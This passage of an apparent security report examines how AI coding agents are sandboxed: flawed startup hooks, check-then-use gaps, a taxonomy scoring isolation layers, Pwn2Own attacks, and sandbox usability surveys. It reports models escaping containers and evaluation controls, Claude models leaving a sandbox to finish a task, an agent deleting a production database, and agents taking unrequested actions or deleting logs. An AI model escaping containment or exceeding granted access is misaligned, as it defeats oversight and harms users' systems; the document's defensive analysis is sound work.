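Two of the flaws in Rashidi's survey took effect before the user accepted the trust prompt. One let project code run, and the other could expose data, including Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65. These flaws may be among Anthropic's three cases, but Anthropic gives no identifiers for them.

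The repair gives the user a real choice, but someone who accepts the settings without reading them is no safer than before. Starting the whole harness inside a virtual machine protects the laptop better, because a hook that runs too early can then damage the project but can't open the developer's other files.

### Do standard components fail less often?

Anthropic found that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held up in its products, while software it had written failed. It had expected this, because well-resourced attackers were testing the standard components long before agents existed. Before launching claude.ai, it therefore focused its review on the newer pieces around those components.

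Anthropic's record is weak evidence about other companies. People report bugs in Claude Code to Anthropic but usually report bugs in Linux to the kernel's maintainers, so Anthropic would hear mostly about failures in its own code even if both kinds of bug were equally common. Anthropic also says that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, but doesn't identify the part that failed. The runc flaw shows that a widely used component can fail too, and such a flaw affects every product built on it.

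The Cowork leak through an approved domain also supports a narrower lesson than the one Anthropic draws, which is that a proxy's rules need close examination whoever wrote its code. The custom proxy checked destinations as designed, and a well-tested proxy with the same allowlist would have let the same files out. The startup flaws are better evidence that new code needs more scrutiny.

Using established components for isolation still seems sensible because it leaves a company more time to review its own combination of startup process, rules and connections between components, which no other company has tested.

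### Checking a file and then opening it

Anthropic advises following symbolic links before checking where they lead, which addresses one version of a common flaw. A path such as `notes/today.txt` is only a name, and the kernel looks up where it leads every time a program uses it.

Following the link first puts the steps in the right order but can leave a gap between them:

1. The software follows any links to find the real file.
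2. It checks that the file is in a permitted folder.
3. It asks the kernel to open the file by its path.

If another program changes where a path leads after the software checks it but before the kernel opens it, the kernel may open a file that the software never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It matters for agents because their commands often have permission to change the folder that the software is checking.

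Software can close this gap by opening the file once and keeping the handle that the kernel returns. The handle stays attached to that file even if the path changes, so the software can check the file behind the handle and then use only the handle. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, a tool that does this where possible. Rex runs scripts, including ones written by agents, and checks each operation against a Cedar policy before making the system call. Sandlock closes the same kind of gap for network connections by using its own copy of the address.

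Agents also create much longer gaps between the check and the action. A browser agent may read a page, wait several seconds for the model to choose an action, and then click on a page that has changed. The agent can't keep a web page from changing the way a program can hold a file open. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 66 tasks in which researchers rewrote prompts, monitored for changes, and combined the check and the action in one tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%.

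Approvals can become outdated in the same way. Anthropic warns that a remote tool may change its behaviour after the user has approved it. A harness can detect changes to local files. According to its README, Hazmat keeps the user's approval of a repository's recommended settings only until the file containing them changes. A harness can't inspect a remote tool's code this way, so it has to check the tool's requests and results each time.

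### How much code has to work

An AI Engineer guide to sandboxes counts hardware and firmware in the trusted computing base, along with all the software needed to enforce the rules. It also notes that adding a shared folder, a proxy or a credential changes the boundary, even if the product is still called a sandbox.

A boundary is easier to check when less code has to be trusted. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a newsletter article, calls for trusted code small enough to audit, which is essentially Anderson's 1972 requirement for a reference monitor. The article puts the monitor that runs a microVM at tens of thousands of lines. However, that monitor usually relies on the host's kernel, so its line count understates how much code has to work for the boundary to hold.

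Detailed rules require more trusted code. The kernel can block every connection by refusing a system call, but to cap an agent's payments at $100 a day, a program outside the agent has to read the amount in each request and add it to the earlier payments that day. Strands Box does this kind of work with two interpreters, software that reads network traffic, and a policy engine.

Brooker concedes, in remarks quoted by Help Net Security, that Strands Box has more code to trust, some of it complex, and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and fuzzed it, feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes and other faults.

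The extra code is worthwhile for decisions the kernel can't make, such as whether a payment is too large. It shouldn't be the only protection for something the agent never needs. If the developer keeps the production key out of the workspace and out of the gateway's reach, a bug in the payment rule can't expose it.

Code size also indicates how much there is to review, but not how well anyone has reviewed it. Cowork's proxy was presumably much smaller than the Linux kernel, yet the proxy was the part that failed.

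### The agent as a capable adversary

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that frontier models could escape containers that the researchers had deliberately weakened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet.

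These results show that a designer can't count on an agent lacking the skill to find a weakness. A test with an older model may therefore be poor evidence of whether the same boundary will hold against a newer one. Neither result shows how often an ordinary coding agent would leave a well-configured sandbox, because Marchand and colleagues assumed a motivated attacker and OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards.

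A designer also has to plan for the boundary to fail. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report groups its fixes under containment, monitoring, alignment (work on what the models try to do) and incident response. Monitoring and incident response still help after an agent has escaped, as long as the agent can't switch them off.

### A scale for comparing sandboxes

The word "isolated" doesn't tell a buyer enough to compare two sandboxes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project, rates sandboxes on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 and a separate score for how detailed the control is. The strength levels below follow the scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

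| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A command with the user's full access |
| 1 | The program's cooperation | Environment variables that direct traffic to a proxy |
| 2 | Separate software that the agent can't bypass from inside | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | The kernel, with limits that nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
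| 4 | Hardware separation, or the absence of the thing at risk | A microVM, or a workspace with no network device |

A proxy that programs can ignore scores 1 on the scale, however sophisticated its rules are. OpenAI's first network block on Windows would have scored 1 because programs could ignore it.

The taxonomy also links the layers to threats. Under the taxonomy, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The next table applies that rule to three of the taxonomy's published ratings. E2B is a cloud service that runs agents' code in microVMs.

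| Product | Files | Network | Credentials | Data theft addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Nono | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Of the three, E2B has the strongest separation from the host, but it fails because the agent can read keys in its environment variables. A single overall score would hide this.

A workspace can pass the rule and still allow theft. Cowork's original design would probably have passed, since it mounted only selected folders, sent traffic through a proxy and kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. But an attacker could still get files out through an approved domain. The scores depend on the kind of mechanism, so a proxy with a dangerous allowlist can score as high as one with a careful allowlist.

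Some scores are debatable even under the project's own rules. A layer with an escape hatch is supposed to score at most 1 for strength, but Claude Code gets 3 for several layers even though a process outside its sandbox can run commands unsandboxed. The scores may be for a setup where the user has turned this option off. Under the scoring rules, a score based only on documents and source code is preliminary and does not replace a security audit.

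The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This works only if the agent has to get past both products. If the agent can reach a tool server that only the weaker product covers, the lower score applies. Each added product also adds more trusted code.

The TechRadar article is by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He says that nearly every score in the taxonomy's data was inferred from documentation, and that the taxonomy doesn't rate what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person. When he tried to score OpenAI's environment from public disclosures, he found too little information for most of the layers, which makes it hard to support his argument that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

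### What a formal specification proves

A formal specification describes a system precisely enough for a computer to check it. Hazmat's developers use TLA+, a language for writing such specifications. The specification lists the states the system can be in, the steps between them, and a rule that should never be broken. A model checker checks every reachable state in the specification and reports any sequence of steps that breaks the rule.

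Specifications are suited to finding errors in the order of steps, which ordinary tests can easily miss. For instance, a specification could reveal that an interrupted setup leaves the agent able to start without its firewall. The subjects of Hazmat's specifications include backups, upgrades, the order of setup and removal, and the structure of its sandbox policies.

The result covers only what is in the model. Help Net Security notes that Hazmat's installed program is separate from the model and can have its own bugs. Checking the model also can't confirm that Seatbelt behaves as assumed.

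A design can also satisfy its specification and still allow what the user fears. According to Hazmat's README in April 2026, an agent could send data over HTTPS to any web address except those on blocked domains. Model checking would not close that route, because the design allowed it.

OpenClaw's *Formal Verification (Security Models)*, written when the project was called Moltbot, similarly says that its models don't prove the full program correct. Many of the models come with a second version containing a realistic bug, which the checker has to find. This guards against a rule so loose that every design would pass.

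*Containment Verification* goes further by proving that the software layer through which an agent acts enforces its policy, whichever of the actions represented in that layer the model requests. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, but it covers only properties that the layer can enforce from the actions and data it represents. If one of those actions is "run this shell command", a proof about the request doesn't establish what the command will do once it starts, so the kernel still has to confine it.

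### Testing the installed system

Tests can find problems that a model leaves out. AI Engineer recommends describing a boundary as a set of claims, each with the evidence it requires. For the claim that only one read-only input may enter, the evidence includes the folder settings actually in force. The developer with the failing test could check the claim that commands can't read `~/.aws` by putting a dummy file there and trying to open it from inside the sandbox. They would have to repeat the check after updates, which may change how the harness or the operating system behaves.

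Ready-made tools can make such checks easier. The taxonomy includes a probe to run inside a sandbox, and the security firm ControlPlane has released another, *sandbox-probe*. A probe is good at finding wrong settings, but it checks only for openings its author thought to test. A probe that starts inside the sandbox would also miss anything the harness did beforehand, including running Claude Code's early hooks.

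People trying to break a product may find what its developers overlooked. In May 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included coding agents for the first time, targeting Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Rashidi reports that entries had to work through ordinary use of the agent and cross a security boundary. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count, nor did attacks that needed permission checks to be off. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. The contest paid $40,000 for one flaw in Codex. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that their makers already knew about.

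The contest is good evidence that the products people use had exploitable flaws, because the contestants had money at stake and no reason to protect the makers. Its results can't be used to rank the products, since the number of successful entries also depends on how many people tried and for how long.

Vendors' own tests deserve more caution. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* cites a test of 18 escape scenarios by Edera, which sells hypervisor-based isolation. Agents escaped from Docker in roughly half of them and from Edera's product in one, which the article attributes to a misconfiguration. It is plausible that Edera's product isolates agents better than Docker, but Edera had an interest in that result.

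### What the research hasn't compared

Published research is little help in choosing between designs. Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers, 31 of them from 2025 or 2026. Five propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six concern access control, such as permissions that expire after each step. None of the 11 compares an isolation system with an access-control system on the same attacks, so a developer can't tell from them which kind stops more, or how much using both would help.

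The developers of these systems also tend to test them against attacks they constructed themselves. One access-control system reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming nobody had compromised the system enforcing it. This shows that the policy blocks those attacks, but it is little evidence that the policy would stop an attacker who targets the enforcing code or finds a gap in the rules.

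Rashidi adds that every enforcement system in the survey assumes a correct policy. ShellSieve's results suggest that this assumption is optimistic, since real developers wrote those faulty denylists. Rashidi thinks policy mistakes could create at least as much real-world risk as enforcement failures, but nobody has measured this.

Test results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In one study of about 7,500 runs, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but the rate rose to 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. A vendor that tested only with the statement included could report a perfect score that wouldn't apply to users who leave it out.

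The survey has its own weaknesses. It is a preprint by one author, who followed citations and didn't search exhaustively, so a comparison he reports as missing may exist in a paper he didn't find. He checked each paper's title and authors but didn't try to reproduce its results. Some of his counts also disagree. For example, in a single paragraph he counts first six and then nine research categories that address more than one underlying cause.

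Rashidi proposes testing several isolation and access-control systems on one shared set of attacks. He also wants developers to test their defences against the bypasses ShellSieve found. This would need no new infrastructure because the collection of bypasses is already public.

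## What does containment cost, and who uses it?

However well a sandbox holds up in tests, it protects only the people who run their agents in it. Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to find out how many people do this and what puts the others off. He recruited 80 respondents through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech, his university. Of these, 68 used coding agents:

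- 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in an isolation environment.
- 7 (10.3%) had done so but stopped.
- 35 (51.5%) had never done so.

A third of the 68 respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks adoption among coding-agent users in general is probably much lower. But his question may also have missed some people who use isolation. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. Counting them would raise the share of current users to 33 of 68, or 49%. Others may have had a sandbox without thinking of it as one, since 26 of the 68 used Codex, whose sandbox starts automatically. The 38.2% therefore probably measures the share who had set up something extra, such as Docker Sandboxes or a full virtual machine.

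Prasakis warns against generalising from the survey. It was informal research for a course, without an ethics review. He wrote the questions himself, and the multiple-choice options may have steered people towards problems he already had in mind.

### Why people do without a sandbox

The 33 present and former sandbox users could name several problems each.

| Problem | Users who named it |
|---|---|
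| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| A different operating system inside the sandbox | 3 |
| Usual tools not working inside | 2 |

Running a site in a virtual machine adds a step for web developers. They normally run an unfinished site on their laptop and open it in a browser through a numbered port. In a virtual machine, the port belongs to that machine, and the laptop's browser can't reach it until someone forwards the port to the laptop.

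Only four people complained about speed, which fits the small delays that Wang and Zheng measured for Sandlock. The main drawback seems to be the time containment takes from users. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven former users said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Most of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox hadn't got far enough to run into these problems. Asked for their reasons, of which they could choose more than one, 21 said they had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good options, nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Making sandboxes easier to use would help people who already want one, but turning them on by default would also reach people who have never thought about them.

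### Five sandboxes compared

Prasakis then compared SideKernel with similar products. From a list of 22 sandboxes, he kept those that run locally on a Mac, use a microVM and offer a command line for coding agents. Six qualified, including his own. He couldn't get VibeBox to work, so he ran 23 tests on the other five. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward.

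| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis acknowledges that he both developed and tested SideKernel. The tests also cover the three kinds of problem he designed SideKernel to solve. Two of the tests involve copying and pasting between the Mac and the agent's session, which only SideKernel supports. Without those two, Docker Sandboxes would lead by 19 to 17. Each test counts equally, so pasting a screenshot counts as much as restricting the agent to approved websites, which SideKernel can't do.

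He didn't always grade in his own favour, though. Under his written definition, a sandbox should fail one of the file-sharing tests if the user has to type a command on the host, but he passed three competitors that require this.

Making a sandbox more convenient can weaken it. SideKernel automatically makes any port the agent opens available on the Mac, which solves the website developer's problem but also lets a hostile agent offer a malicious service there. From inside the sandbox, Claude can request a file that is outside the shared folder, and the user approves the request in a macOS dialog. This is easier than copying the file by hand, but it brings back approval prompts. SideKernel cannot test native Mac apps, because its microVM runs Linux.

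### Fewer prompts, wider access

In return for this effort, users get fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% when it added the process sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the drop, and a count of prompts doesn't show how much time users saved or whether harmful actions became rarer.

Users approved about 93% of prompts when they saw 50, and they might pay more attention if they saw only eight. But commands that stay within the sandbox's limits mostly run without a prompt, so the remaining prompts are more likely to be requests to go beyond those limits, and a careless approval matters more.

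Such approvals can accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documentation of 21 agent products. Many let the user choose "always allow" or approve a whole session at once, and widening the agent's access during a session was usually easier than narrowing it. Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep. Suppose the developer with the failing test permanently allows a file-sharing site so that the agent can download one dataset. In a later session, a planted instruction could make the agent upload the source code to that site without asking the developer for approval.

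Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The incident shows that overly broad access is dangerous, but not that the access built up through a series of small approvals. Their claim that users rarely narrow access once they have widened it is plausible, but they didn't study any users.

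A sandbox may also lead people to give an agent larger jobs and more folders because they feel safer. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often. They may be supervising more efficiently by stepping in only when something goes wrong. Anthropic warns that this depends on users noticing when the agent goes off track, which becomes harder as its commands grow more complicated and they run several agents at once. Neither Anthropic nor Wang and colleagues measured whether people with a sandbox grant more access than people without one.

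### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do. Its example is this command:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

Most developers can work out that a command deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders, and decide whether they need any of those files. Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to do so. When approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks, Anthropic wants an administrator to set a boundary that is always on. In Claude Cowork, for example, a company's administrators can list the folders that employees may share with the agent.

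Claude Code's process sandbox adds little delay but relies on the user to interpret commands. Cowork has to start a full virtual machine but doesn't rely on the user to interpret commands. Anthropic lists no reliance on the user for Cowork, but users still choose which folder to share and which online services to connect. An office worker who shares a folder containing the whole department's contracts is making a security decision, even though it involves reading no code.

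The rule may also give developers too much freedom, because Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed that people who are able to judge a command may not stop to do it. Developers therefore also need some limits they can't override, such as NVIDIA's proposed company-wide list of forbidden paths.

Administrators know which systems the company can't do without, and developers know which files a particular repair will need, but neither group knows both. A company could therefore have its administrators set the outer limits and let developers choose narrower ones for each task. Someone working alone has no administrator, so the product's default settings determine many of the outer limits.

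### Which limits the software enforces

Of the 21 products Wang and colleagues examined, 16 let people limit the tools, files, networks or environments an agent can use. There are six main ways to set these limits, and some are enforced more strongly than others.

| How someone sets the limit | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | Copilot CLI's lists of allowed and denied tools | Ordinary code in the harness |
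| A configuration file | Gemini CLI's policy file | Ordinary code in the harness |
| A choice of mode | Codex's workspace-write mode | The operating system |
| An administrator's console | Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models and agents | The cloud platform |
| Sign-in permissions | Google's Agent Development Kit | The sign-in system |
| Plain language | Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md` file | Nothing except the model's own compliance |

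Plain language is the easiest of these for an office worker, but it is also the weakest.

Wang and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. Ordinary code enforces two of the four kinds of rule they found that end users write: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and Copilot CLI's options. Both require some knowledge of commands, so the conclusion fits office workers better than developers.

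They suggest that software could translate plain-language rules into ones that a program can enforce, but this is still unreliable. In AgentSpec, a research system, the rules a language model generated covered only about 71% of what was needed. A user who can't read the rules would have trouble noticing what was missing. Wang and colleagues propose having a person review and edit the model's draft, which again takes some expertise.

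The survey argues that people must stay involved in security decisions, partly because none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. But companies may use approval prompts because they are easy to build, so their popularity isn't strong evidence that they work. The survey describes the market in April 2026, and Anthropic has since made auto mode, which uses a classifier, the default in Claude Code.

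### What official guidance recommends

Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which offers advice to governments and companies. Much of it concerns access:

- Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.
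- Each agent should have its own identity and keys, with only the permissions its task requires.
- Organisations should isolate agents to limit the damage from a failure, and should keep agents from writing to logs.
- An agent's access should start small and grow in stages, and operators should reduce it again if evaluations show problems.
- The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. They shouldn't leave this to the agent.

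The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs even though the employee doesn't. If the company had given the agent access only to the files it updates, the agent couldn't have deleted the logs.

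The advice to stick to low-risk tasks is far stricter than current practice. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. It argues that capable agents are too useful to hold back if their possible damage can be limited. The agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Both favour strong boundaries, but they disagree about how much to entrust to an agent while those boundaries are still new.

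The agencies also list outbound network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval. Asking someone to approve every connection would soon recreate approval fatigue, so an allowlist approved in advance would be more practical.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring, alerts about unusual behaviour and a way to halt an agent. Live monitoring is difficult with Claude Cowork because a company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

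The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to test how existing identity standards apply to agents. It would cover how to identify an agent, decide what it is authorized to do, link it to the person it acts for, log its actions, and track where its data came from. The draft sets no requirements, and NIST is asking the public how to address open questions. One is how to apply least privilege, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder described half a century ago, to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

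The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November 2026 talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the draft's authors. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The project is planned to produce a practical guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories. It will deal first with agents inside companies, where administrators can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents that individuals run for themselves to a possible later stage.
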